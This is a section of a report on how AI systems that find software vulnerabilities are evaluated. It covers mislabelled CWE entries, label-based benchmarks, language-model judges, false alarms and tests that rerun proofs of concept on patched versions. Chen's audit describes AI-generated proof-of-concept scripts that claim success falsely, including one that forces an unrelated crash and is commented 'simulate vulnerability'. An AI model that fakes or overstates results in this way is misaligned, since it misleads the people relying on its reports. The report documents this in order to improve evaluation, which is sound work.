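### Crash types, root causes and chains

When AddressSanitizer stops a program, it reports a crash type, such as "heap-buffer-overflow", and whether the program was reading or writing. This describes the moment the program misused memory, but the programmer's mistake may be somewhere else. MITRE's entry for CWE-121 warns that such tools report "the error condition - not the original mistake".

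MITRE's *CWE-787* gives the example of a program that reserves memory for a list of items and puts a marker after the last one. The programmer reserved a slot for each item but forgot the marker, so the program writes it just past the end of the reserved memory. This off-by-one error (CWE-193) makes the buffer too small (CWE-131), which causes an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). AddressSanitizer would report only the write, but the sensible repair is to reserve one more slot.

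Under MITRE's root-cause principle, the off-by-one error is the preferred label for this chain of weaknesses, but MITRE also allows CWE-787. Its advice for CWE-787, reproduced in GCVE's *Out-of-bounds Write*, is to look at the errors that may have led to the write. An evaluator who takes the correct labels from sanitizer reports would mark "off-by-one error" wrong, even though it is more useful to whoever has to fix the code. A fairer evaluation would record the whole chain, accept any link in it as a correct label, and report separately how often the system identified the original mistake.

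Crash reports can still correct a bad label. The NVD labels CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, as an out-of-bounds write. But AddressSanitizer reported a one-byte read, and the fix adds the missing character that marks the end of a piece of text. Nong and colleagues conclude that the label should be out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), which is certainly better than the NVD's label. By MITRE's own principle, though, one could trace the flaw a step further back and label it improper null termination (CWE-170), since the program read too far only because the end marker was missing.

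### How often labels are wrong

Nong and colleagues audited the NVD's labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software that were disclosed from 2017 to 2026 and have public fixes on GitHub. Their system gathers evidence from the advisory, the fix and the code, and predicts the best label from 842 CWE entries. It relies on MITRE's definitions rather than training on NVD labels, since a system trained on those labels could learn the errors it was supposed to find. When the prediction differs from the NVD's label, a language model from another company judges the disagreement.

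| Outcome | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The NVD and the audit system chose the same label | 49.7% |
| The two labels overlap, and both are defensible | 25.0% |
| The NVD's label is a defensible alternative | 6.4% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 3.6% |
| The NVD was right and the audit system was wrong | 15.3% |

The judging model rated the NVD's label at least defensible in 96.4% of cases, so the top row does not show that half of the labels are wrong. Two of the researchers checked all 564 contradictions by hand and confirmed 434 of them, or 2.8% of all records. The true share of wrong labels may be a little higher, because the judging model had missed 8 of 50 known mislabels in an earlier test.

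The audit system chose exactly the right label for 85 of 100 test vulnerabilities. But the researchers had kept only vulnerabilities for which two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right, so the test left out ambiguous cases, which are harder to label.

Reliability varies a lot by class. The audit system and the NVD chose the same label for 89% of records labelled cross-site scripting, but only 47% of those labelled out-of-bounds write and 22% of those labelled use-after-free. Most of the differences among memory errors concerned the level of detail, but evidence contradicted 12% of heap-based overflow labels. For authorization errors, only 18% of labels matched exactly, but the judging model attributed 51% of all cases to mistakes by the audit system, so the audit provides little evidence about how good those labels are. People have trouble with this area too. In Help Net Security's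 *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, notes that "authentication" and "authorization" have no universally accepted definitions.

The most common error, in 23% of the confirmed mislabels, was naming a consequence instead of the root cause. Another 21% named the wrong member of the right family, such as a write instead of a read. A benchmark's developers can't fix these errors with a few substitution rules, because the 434 mislabels require 384 different corrections. Selecting only severe vulnerabilities doesn't help either, because the evidence contradicted 3.5% of labels on critical flaws and 3.7% on medium ones.

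Some of the variation arises because more than one organisation assigns labels. The organisation that issues a CVE identifier can supply a CWE label, and the NVD can add its own. Nong and colleagues found records on which the two disagree, and others where the NVD added a wrong label to a right one. But a difference is not always an error. For example, a vendor may write "heap-based buffer overflow" where an NVD analyst, working from the smaller CWE view, writes "out-of-bounds write".

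The rate of exact matches varied by about 70 percentage points between issuing organisations, more than it did between years, projects or programming languages. Nong and colleagues therefore recommend using the issuer as a guide to a label's reliability. Some of that variation may reflect the kinds of flaws each organisation handles. Wordfence, which had an exact-match rate of 84%, specialises in WordPress, website software in which cross-site scripting is common and easy to label.

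In MITRE's work on the Top 25, an automatic scan selected 9,468 records, 24% of the total, for possible relabelling. Their labels were too abstract, belonged to entries that people often misuse, or differed from what keywords in the description suggested. MITRE asked the issuing organisations to review these records and received answers on 2,459. Some answers confirmed the existing label, so the 9,468 records can't all be counted as mislabelled.

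Summers warns that language models trained on abstract or incorrect labels tend to reproduce them "just faster and at scale". If the answer key also comes from the NVD, a system could earn points for repeating the database's mistakes. Anyone grading a system's labels should therefore check the key by hand against the code and the fix.

### Other ways to sort flaws

Some evaluators sort flaws by the crash type that the sanitizer reports. This takes very little effort, and anyone who runs the same test on the same build should get the same answer. For the greeting program, the crash type would be "stack-buffer-overflow", with a note that the program was writing to memory. But a flaw that triggers no sanitizer has no crash type, and two unrelated mistakes can have the same crash type.

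The OWASP Top 10, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists ten broad risks to web applications, such as injection and broken access control. It suits reports to managers and tests of web applications. Each heading covers many CWE entries, so the list is too coarse for judging whether a system understood a flaw. Memory errors like the one in the greeting program have no heading of their own. CWE includes the OWASP headings only as groupings, so they can't be used to label a flaw.

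The Bugs Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a vulnerability as a chain of steps. Each step has a cause, an operation that went wrong and a consequence, which becomes the cause of the next step. In MITRE's example of the forgotten marker, a wrong calculation produces too small a size, the program uses that size to reserve a buffer, and writing to the buffer puts data past its end. A grader could give credit for each step that a system explains correctly. But somebody would have to write such a description for every flaw in the benchmark, since CVE records don't normally contain one.

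CWE remains the practical choice for most evaluations because existing records use it. When a flaw causes a crash, it makes sense to record the crash type as well, in a separate field, so that nobody mistakes it for the root cause.

### How the choice of average can reverse a ranking

Even with perfect labels, researchers must decide how to combine results from different classes. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might contain 90 memory-safety flaws and 10 authorization flaws.

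| | Memory-safety flaws found | Authorization flaws found | Pooled success rate | Average of the two class rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 73% | 45% |
| **System B** | 54 of 90 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 62% | 70% |

System A has the higher pooled rate, which weights every flaw equally, while System B has the higher average over classes, which weights every class equally. In that average, one authorization flaw counts as much as nine memory-safety flaws. The average is therefore sensitive to luck in the small authorization class, where finding one more flaw raises a system's average by five points.

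Neither figure is the correct one in general. Someone choosing a system should weight the classes by how often they expect to meet them. If these success rates carried over to their own code, System A would find more flaws only if memory errors made up more than about 78% of the total. (If severity matters as well, the weights should reflect that.)

The average over classes also depends on how finely the researchers divide them. Suppose they split the memory-safety flaws into out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes, use-after-free and null-pointer errors, and each system does equally well on all four. System A now has the higher average over the five classes, 66% to System B's 64%, although neither has found anything new. A study that reports such an average should list its classes and the number of tasks in each.

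### Do benchmarks favour flaws that are easy to check?

Benchmarks that rely on crashes favour some weakness classes over others. FuzzingBrain-Bench counts only faults that a model triggers through a harness. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, takes its tasks from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Neither benchmark is likely to include missing permission checks.

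Judging by the records in the audit by Nong and colleagues, a benchmark consisting almost entirely of memory errors is far from a typical sample of disclosed open-source vulnerabilities. Five memory-error labels (out-of-bounds read, out-of-bounds write, null-pointer dereference, use-after-free and heap-based overflow) account for 12% of the records. Some memory errors carry other labels, but C and C++ projects, where most memory errors occur, supply only 29% of the records. Cross-site scripting alone accounts for 16%.

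Other benchmarks contain a different mix of weakness classes. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on security agents, cites CVE-Bench, which tests agents against running vulnerable software and so can include flaws that cause no crash. The review also found that assessment methods were often not comparable, so a difference in scores between two benchmarks may have little to do with the classes they contain.

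One defence of crash-based benchmarks is that memory errors are both common and severe, and the Top 25 supports it. Seven of its 25 entries are memory errors. For each entry, MITRE also lists how many of the vulnerabilities in its data appear in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Memory errors account for 39 of the 123 listed, or about a third, although a vulnerability with two labels may count twice. Missing authorization ranks fourth in the Top 25 but has none. These counts may partly reflect which attacks come to CISA's attention, but they are evidence against the claim that benchmarks neglect the flaws attackers use most.

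In the same figures, OS command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the underlying system, has 20 known exploited vulnerabilities, more than any other entry, and missing authentication has 11. Neither has to cause a crash. The severity of memory errors is a good reason to give them a large share of a benchmark, perhaps a third or more, but it doesn't justify leaving out the other classes or presenting a success rate on crashes as a success rate on vulnerabilities in general.

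## Judging findings against labels, without running the program

The oldest way to test a vulnerability detector is to give it code already labelled vulnerable or safe and compare its verdicts with the labels. Researchers don't have to build or run the code, so they can easily test a system on thousands of examples. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection. In 88% of them, the task was a yes-or-no question about a single function (a named block of code that does one job).

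### How a fix becomes a label

The labels usually come from a project's history. Researchers look for CVE records that link to the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the flaw. For every function that the commit changed, they label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also label unchanged functions safe. If they also want to mark where the flaw was, they use the lines that the fix deleted or altered.

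Suppose the greeting server's developers add the missing length check. They give the copying function an extra parameter for the buffer's size, update the two functions that call it, and tidy the spacing in a fourth function. This method labels all four functions vulnerable, although only one contains the flaw. A detector that correctly classifies the other three as not vulnerable is marked wrong on each of them.

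Such mistakes were common in the early datasets. Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each of three popular ones, and found 39 correct labels in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. Knock-on edits, like the updated callers, caused 38% to 66% of the errors, and unrelated edits caused 8% to 31%. In Devign, more than half of the errors came from commits that had not fixed a vulnerability, because its creators had chosen commits by searching their messages for security-related words. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) had already described the same kinds of error.

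Auditors don't fully agree on what makes a label correct. *DiverseVul* (2023) reports that 25% of BigVul's labels are accurate, but it counts a label as wrong if the flaw is spread over several functions and nobody could recognise it from the labelled function alone.

Even when a label is correct, the code shown may not be enough to work it out. One function in DiverseVul divides by a number that its caller supplies, so it crashes only if some caller can pass zero. In all 151 functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed as vulnerable, the vulnerability depended on something outside the function. They also tried to invent a plausible program in which each of 90 functions labelled safe would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

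Detectors nevertheless scored well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose only input was how often each word occurred in a function. On BigVul it reached an F1 score of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) A high score on BigVul is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned what makes code vulnerable. The result doesn't prove that the published detectors also relied on word counts, and on DiverseVul the word-count classifier did much worse than the best detector.

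### PrimeVul and its successors

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tried to repair the labels. Their dataset, PrimeVul, labels a function as vulnerable only if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the CVE description points to it. In hand-checked samples, the two rules gave correct labels 86% and 92% of the time. Ding and colleagues also removed exact copies and tested models only on commits newer than those in the training data. StarCoder2, a model that had scored 68% F1 on BigVul, scored 3% on PrimeVul. Part of the drop came from the mismatch between training and test data, since the model scored 18% when trained on PrimeVul instead.

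Those results are only of historical interest because the models are long out of date. Papers such as *SecCodePRM* (2026) still use the dataset, and newer datasets build on its rules.

The most recent is VulSpot, which Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) describe in *Beyond the Diff*. It has 503,332 functions in 21 languages and covers CVEs up to October 2026. A monthly update adds flaws that existing models cannot have seen in training. Ouchebara and Dupont keep doubtful labels but give each vulnerable function a confidence tier, so users can decide how strict to be. The usual method marks the lines that a fix deleted or changed, so it finds no faulty line in about 27% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, where the fix only added code, such as a missing check. For these, VulSpot marks the existing statement that the new code protects, which in the greeting program would be the copy.

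The Linux kernel supplies 75% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions, so a score on the full set largely measures performance on one project. For this reason, Ouchebara and Dupont also offer a version with fewer kernel flaws. They have yet to audit the confidence tiers by hand, but a small check of other data gives some idea of what an audit might find. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, read 60 functions that had passed rules much like PrimeVul's and found that 10 did not contain the cause of the vulnerability. That error rate may be tolerable in training data, but in a test it can obscure the difference between two good systems.

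### Why benchmarks pair vulnerable and fixed code

Ding and colleagues also popularised a stricter way of scoring, in which a model sees the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function separately and gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. The two versions often differ by a line or two, so a model cannot succeed by flagging any code that looks dangerous.

A hypothetical benchmark of 100 pairs shows what this adds. One system calls every version vulnerable, and another guesses at random. A third labels both versions correctly in 40 pairs, calls both vulnerable in 30, and calls both safe in the other 30.

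| | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | F1 | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always "vulnerable"** | 100 | 100 | 67% | 0% |
| **Coin toss** | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| **Some understanding** | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40% |

The system that has learned nothing scores almost as well on F1 as the one that has learned something, but it ranks last under paired scoring, below random guessing.

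In PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-4 called both versions vulnerable 54% to 72% of the time, depending on the prompt. It labeled both versions correctly in at most 13% of pairs, compared with 23% for random guessing.

Pairs can penalize a correct answer, because the fixed version may contain other flaws. A model that detects one of them and answers "vulnerable" is marked wrong. Scoring the explanation instead of the verdict avoids this problem. The model gets credit if it describes the known flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Liu and Böhme score their system, Creed, this way. It explained the known flaw in 39 of 50 vulnerable functions, but in six of those cases it also reported the flaw after the fix, which leaves 33 correct pairs.

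### Four grades of match

Once a system gives reasons, a grader has to decide how much of a report must match the known flaw. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the possible standards can lead to different verdicts. A function that fetches message headers requests memory for a list of messages. If the list has length zero, the request returns a null pointer, an address that points to no usable memory, and the program crashes when it tries to use the list. The function could also crash if a different pointer, to data about the connection, were null. One line of code uses both pointers.

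Suppose the official fix concerns the message list, but a system reports the other pointer.

| Grade of match | What the report must get right | Does the report pass? |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | That the code is vulnerable | Yes |
| **Location** | The file, function or line | Yes |
| **Class** | The type of flaw, usually a CWE entry | Yes |
| **Cause** | Which mistake leads to the failure, and under what conditions | No |

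Only the last grade shows that the system found the flaw in question. But a report can pass a later grade and fail an earlier one. For example, it can explain the cause correctly and still be marked wrong on class, because several CWE entries may fit one flaw. So it makes sense to publish a separate score for each grade.

Results differ greatly depending on whether a grader checks only the verdict or also the explanation. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities and their fixes, and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on a wrong explanation. In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and described the faulty line as "good practice", so a developer who trusted the report would have repaired the wrong line.

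Some researchers settle for matching location and class, which people can check quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two authors accepted a finding if its class, web address and input parameter matched those in the public proof of concept, and they disagreed in fewer than five cases. This method works well for websites, where one parameter seldom has two flaws of the same class, but it would not have caught the mix-up between the two pointers.

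### ChainVul

ChainVul, published in November 2026, is an attempt to grade causes systematically. Sun and colleagues describe each of its 1,000 vulnerabilities by a root-cause chain, which has two parts. One is a set of statements from the code, divided into key statements, without which the flaw could not occur, and supporting statements that connect them. The other is a set of conditions that trace the flaw from its source to the point of failure. For the message list, the conditions are:

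- the memory function returns a null pointer (the source);
- the header function stores that pointer as its message list (the propagation);
- the header function then uses the list (the sink, where the failure happens).

This describes every route to the crash, so a report can trace the problem forwards or backwards and still match. A language model extracted the chains using a code-analysis tool. Annotators checked 100 of the chains by hand and found that they contained 87.8% of the key statements on average, and that 98 had the right conditions.

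The system under test examines the vulnerable and the fixed version. A report matches if it cites every key statement and satisfies every condition. A pair counts as correct if at least one report on the vulnerable version matches and none on the fixed version does. The rule about key statements seems too strict in places. In the example, the program uses the list in two places and both are key statements, so a report that correctly followed the null pointer to just one of them would fail. But the scoring is lenient about reports that don't match. It ignores them, so a system could add twenty imaginary flaws to each correct report without lowering its score.

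To see how much the surrounding code matters, Sun and colleagues tested four plain models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. In 60% of the vulnerabilities, the chain led to code outside the parts that the fix had changed. Giving the models that code raised F1 by 7.5 to 13 points and the share of correct pairs by about 6 to 16 points. Even then, most of the models did worse on these cases than on flaws that the changed code fully explains, though GPT-5.5, the strongest, did about equally well on both. These scores overstate how well the models would do on their own, because somebody who knew the answer had selected the code for them.

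Agents have to find the relevant code themselves, and the ones Sun and colleagues tested did this well. They ran two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, each with GPT-5.5 and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning. Hiding all the irrelevant code barely improved the agents' results. On average, the agents had looked at 96% of a flaw's key statements when they found it and 87% when they missed it. Most misses were therefore failures to understand code the agent had already opened.

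Sun and colleagues also gave agents and plain models the same preselected code. Working as an agent raised DeepSeek's F1 by 11.7 points and its share of correct pairs by 15 points, but it slightly lowered both scores for GPT-5.5. The stronger model could apparently do the reasoning needed in one go.

The results by class come from GPT-5.5 alone and measure how much the extra code helped, not how difficult each class is. The extra code helped least with incorrect calculations (CWE-682) and injection (CWE-74), where a single statement often contains the whole mistake. It helped more with use-after-free and double-free errors, because the model has to follow a piece of memory from when the program allocates it to when the program frees it. It helped similarly with endless loops and runaway recursion. A benchmark that shows models only the changed functions will therefore underestimate the models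 more on some classes than on others.

### Language models as judges

Comparing thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model do it. ChainVul uses GPT-5.5 as the judge. Sun and colleagues had people grade 400 reports, then measured how often the judge agreed with the human grades and how often the naive method of counting any report as a success did.

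| Model that wrote the reports | Agreement with people: any report counts | Agreement with people: GPT-5.5 judges the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 58% | 78% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning** | 56% | 66% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning** | 40% | 73% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 35% | 73% |

The judge is clearly better than the naive method, but it still gets between a fifth and a third of reports wrong. GPT-5.5, the judge, is also one of the models being evaluated, and we can't tell from these figures whether its errors favour its own reports. The four models kept the same ranking when Sun and colleagues replaced the judge's decisions with human ones, so the ranking deserves more trust than the scores.

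Other judges have done much better. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare a model's stated cause with the known one, and experts overturned 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write code-checking tools, compared Claude Opus 5 with the majority view of three people on 600 judgements, including whether a warning was a false positive. They agreed on 93%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.85. The judge in *VulInstruct* did better than ChainVul's but worse than these two.

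Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this spread. Lu and colleagues asked whether two short statements of a cause meant the same thing, whereas ChainVul's judge checks a report against a list of statements and conditions. A study should therefore measure agreement on its own task rather than rely on another study's figure. Liu and Böhme took two further precautions that others could copy. They used a judge from a different company than the models it graded, and they checked every match it accepted by hand so that its mistakes could not inflate the results.

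### False alarms in a test of eight models

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues paid more attention to false alarms in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026), which covers six general-purpose models and two specialised ones. The authors work for SuperIntel, which built both specialised models, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion that security needs specialised models.

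In the white-box part, models read 150 C, Java and Python functions, 72 of which were safe. To score on a vulnerable function, a model also had to name the exact CWE entry.

| Model | Flaws identified, of 78 | False alarms, of 72 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SuperIntel Defense-LLM** | 66 | 7 | 10% |
| **Codex 5.3** | 64 | 11 | 15% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 70 | 20 | 28% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 58 | 24 | 33% |
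| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 71 | 26 | 36% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 72 | 31 | 43% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 70 | 33 | 46% |

SuperIntel's model came first, but it beat Codex 5.3 by only four fewer false alarms and two more flaws found, which could easily be luck. There is stronger evidence that several models found nearly all the flaws largely because they flagged so much of the code as vulnerable.

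These rates would be worse in practice than they look, because about half of the test functions were vulnerable. If only 10 functions in 1,000 were vulnerable, Codex 5.3's rates would give a reviewer about 8 real flaws and 151 false alarms, a precision of 5%. An agent that investigates possible flaws before reporting them should do better than a model that must answer immediately.

In the black-box part, the systems attacked five running web applications without seeing the source code. Although this involves running a program, Dahiya and colleagues still scored the findings against a list of 118 known flaws. Claude Code found 17 of them with a simple prompt and 36 when security tools were added. Detailed testing procedures for each class of flaw brought the number to 83. For the first two setups, the paper's abstract gives lower coverage (4–8% and 10–19%) than these totals imply.

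The last variant introduced deterministic confirmation. The model still chose what to try, but ordinary program code decided whether an attack had worked, for instance by checking whether one user's response contained another user's data. This version found 68 flaws, 15 fewer than before. It also did not use the external security tools, so the stricter confirmation may not be the only reason for the drop.

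In return, users should get fewer false alarms. That is plausible, since 45 of the 93 findings from Gemini 3.1 Pro were false when it followed the detailed procedures and judged the evidence itself. But Dahiya and colleagues give no comparable count for the deterministic version. They write that it cannot produce false positives "by construction", and elsewhere that its false-positive rate is below 20%. The weaker claim is more believable. Applying a fixed rule can't produce imagined evidence, but whoever wrote the rule may have overlooked a harmless response that satisfies it.

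### What a match can establish

Matching against labels is a good test of how well a system reads code. If it names the right cause in the vulnerable version and drops the complaint once the fix is in place, it has probably understood the mistake. Small changes to the code can test this further. Lu and colleagues renamed variables and inserted code that does nothing into 100 simple programs, without changing how they worked. With a basic prompt, the models' F1 for correct reasoning fell by an average of 27 points, so some of the apparent understanding had depended on superficial cues. (The newest of those models date from 2025.)

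Labels are also useful for measuring false alarms, if the code they mark as safe really is safe. Usually researchers know only that a fixed function no longer has one particular flaw. Liu and Böhme examined the first finding that Creed reported for each of their 50 functions. Only 23 matched the known vulnerability, which would suggest a precision of 46%. But another 14 were real flaws missing from the labels, so the true precision was 74%.

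The remaining 13 findings were false. In ten of them, Creed had correctly identified the conditions that would make the function fail, but code elsewhere in the program prevented those conditions from arising. A report on the greeting server could likewise match the label fully even if the server rejects long names before copying them. Somebody has to run the program to settle whether an attacker's input reaches the reported code and what happens when it does, because comparing texts can't settle either question.

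## Crashes and the test against the patched version

If a forty-byte name makes the greeting server write outside its buffer, the missing length check clearly matters. But a crash alone does not identify the flaw that caused it, so researchers often rerun the same input on a version of the program with the official fix.

### What a sanitizer crash proves

Suppose someone builds the greeting server with AddressSanitizer and sends it a forty-byte name. The sanitizer stops the program at the seventeenth byte, the first outside the buffer, and reports the error and the function calls that led to it.

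Such a crash proves that this build of the program misused memory at this point when given this input. It is strong evidence because it records what the program did, and anyone with the same build and input can check it. Researchers often call a proof of concept (PoC) that has passed such a check a proof of vulnerability (PoV), though that name slightly overstates what the check proves.

The crash alone doesn't establish which flaw caused it. Suppose the server also has a logging function that copies the name into a second buffer that is too small. A long name could then cause an out-of-bounds write in either the greeting code or the logging code. A crash in the logging code wouldn't support a report about the missing length check in the greeting code.

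The crash also doesn't show that an attacker could send the input. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 98 flaws in the Linux kernel that an ordinary user can trigger. GPT-5.5's PoCs succeeded on 73 of them when run with the administrator's powers, but 49 of those 73 stopped working when replayed as an ordinary user. In later runs restricted to an ordinary user's powers, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98, which showed that an ordinary user could trigger most of the flaws. The earlier crashes had not shown this.

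### The same input on two versions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the *CyberGym* benchmark around the patched-version test. They collected 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, which keeps the input that first revealed each flaw. To find each fix, they looked for the first commit after which that input no longer caused a crash. They then gave agents the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and asked for a proof of concept (PoC). A PoC succeeds if it causes a sanitizer crash in the old version but not in the fixed one.

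The test works because the two versions are nearly identical. The median fix in CyberGym changes seven lines in one file. If a crash disappears after such a small change, it probably depended on the code the developers repaired. A crash caused by a badly written harness should appear on both versions and so fail the test. But each result has more than one possible explanation.

| Old version | Fixed version | Verdict | Possible explanations |
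|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash** | No crash | Accept | The PoC triggered the target flaw, or a different flaw that the same update removed or made unreachable |
| **Crash** | Crash | Reject | The script forces a crash in any version, the PoC triggered a different flaw, the fix is incomplete, or the "fixed" build doesn't contain the fix |
| **No crash** | No crash | Reject | The PoC is wrong, the sanitizer cannot detect this kind of flaw, or the crash happens only sometimes |

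The best CyberGym results in 2025 were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full benchmark and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview led with 83.1%, according to LLM Stats' *CyberGym* page. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the company depthfirst, attributes some of the remaining failures to proofs of concept that trigger a different bug and to descriptions that don't match the patch. It argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills.

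These scores are for reproducing a flaw that someone has already described, which is much easier than finding one. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 9% with it.

### An audit of 102 demonstrations

CyberGym's graders control both versions of each program, but many other AI-generated PoCs come with a script that runs the attack and reports whether it worked. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, August 2026) audited 102 such cases, all published with a 2025 paper by Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino on reproducing known vulnerabilities with language models. For each case, Chen wrote down in advance what a successful attack should look like, based on the CVE's description in the NVD.

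In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained a different CVE identifier from the folder it was in, a mismatch visible before anything ran. This was sometimes more than a clerical error. For example, a folder labelled CVE-2023-25668 contained a test for CVE-2023-25676, another flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

Chen then graded the evidence by asking four questions about each case.

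| Evidence | Question | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Did the run produce a crash, an error report or a success message? | 34 of 87 runs |
| **Matching behaviour** | Does the signal match what the CVE describes? | 23 of 34 |
| **Benign control** | Does the signal disappear when the script uses a harmless input? | 9 of 19 |
| **Patched version** | Does the signal disappear on the fixed version? | 10 of 30 |

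The 87 runs covered the 82 cases left after a pilot of 20, plus five repeated from the pilot. Four of the 30 verdicts on patched versions come from the pilot. Only two cases met Chen's standard for strict confirmation, which required matching behaviour, a passed control and a clean run on the patched version. One was a cross-site scripting flaw in the web framework Beego. The old version returned the attacker's script unchanged, and the patched version made it harmless.

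CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how a convincing demonstration can fail. The real vulnerability lets a remote party crash OpenSSL by sending a malformed extension while setting up an encrypted connection. The script in the audit called an OpenSSL function directly, with a null pointer in place of a connection, and never sent such an extension. The program crashed with a segmentation fault, which the operating system raises when a program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use. This matched the crash Chen had written down in advance, so the case passed the first two checks.

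Chen then ran the script on OpenSSL 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix, and the program crashed again. The crash was real but unrelated to CVE-2020-1967, because the function cannot handle a null pointer in any version. The script also contained the comment "simulate vulnerability".

Of the 30 signals, 20 persisted on the patched build, but some of those 20 PoCs may have been correct. Some of the affected programs came from old operating-system releases whose package archives contain no fix, so the supposedly patched build was still vulnerable and a correct PoC should still have worked. Chen does not say how many of the 20 this explains. Before rejecting a PoC, an evaluator should confirm that the patched build contains the fix, for example by checking that a PoC known to work on the vulnerable build fails on the patched one.

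In the audit, Chen also compared each script's own verdict with the result on the patched build, and counted a signal as genuine if it disappeared on that build.

| | Signal disappeared (genuine) | Signal persisted (not genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| **Script reported a trigger** | 6 (true positives) | 11 (false positives) |
| **Script reported no trigger** | 4 (false negatives) | 9 (true negatives) |

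Three figures follow from the table:

Sensitivity = 6 / (6 + 4) = 60%

Specificity = 9 / (9 + 11) = 45%

Chance that a reported trigger was genuine = 6 / (6 + 11) = 35%

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of false signals that the scripts correctly dismissed. The last figure, the scripts' precision, is low. It is also almost the same as the share of genuine signals among all the cases (10 out of 30, or 33%), so the scripts' verdicts gave almost no information about which signals were genuine.

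The false negatives could involve serious flaws. In a pilot run of Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), which lets an attacker run code through the logging library Log4j, the attack worked, but the script reported a failure because it checked for a marker file that the attack never created. There was also a false positive, in which a script for a flaw in the programming language Rust counted a deliberate error stop as the vulnerability.

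Chen calls the results exploratory, and they come from the artifacts of a single benchmark. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 83% for sensitivity and from 26% to 66% for specificity. The definition of "genuine" is also generous, since five of the ten signals that disappeared on the patched build did not match the behaviour the CVE describes. The audit shows that a script's success message needs checking and that even a real crash of the expected kind can be irrelevant, but given these limits it does not establish that two-thirds of AI-generated PoCs are false.

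### When the fixed version still crashes

Rejecting every PoC that crashes the patched version can discard valuable findings. During the CyberGym evaluation, agents produced 759 such PoCs. Wang and colleagues ran them on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, they identified nine zero-days, vulnerabilities that were not publicly known when the agents found them. These flaws had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

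Other crashes came from incomplete fixes. Wang and colleagues looked for PoCs whose crash report on the fixed version resembled the original report on the old one, then checked by hand whether the two had the same cause. They found 18 incomplete patches. In these cases the agent had reproduced the right flaw, but the benchmark's "fixed" version was still vulnerable. The researchers replaced those versions with later ones that fully removed the flaw.

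SEC-bench Pro handles such cases by adding a third version. It contains 344 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. Before admitting a vulnerability to the benchmark, Lee and colleagues run a known PoC several times on the vulnerable and fixed builds, with a separate oracle for each. One crash of the expected type on the vulnerable build is enough to show the flaw. On the fixed build, every run must end without the PoC taking effect, because some flaws depend on timing and a single run can end cleanly even when the flaw is present.

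The grading process runs an agent's proofs of concept (PoCs) on the vulnerable, fixed and latest builds, with up to three attempts on each. A language model then compares the results with the expected source file, flaw and error type. A crash on the fixed build doesn't automatically disqualify a PoC, but the model should reject the PoC if the evidence points to an unrelated bug.

Lee and colleagues compared this judge with two simpler rules. They reviewed the PoCs by hand and settled on 464 genuine successes across six agents. The totals for each rule are:

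| Rule | Successes credited | Wrongly credited | Genuine successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any crash on the vulnerable build** | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| **Crash on the vulnerable build, clean exit on the fixed one** | 289 | 29 | 204 |
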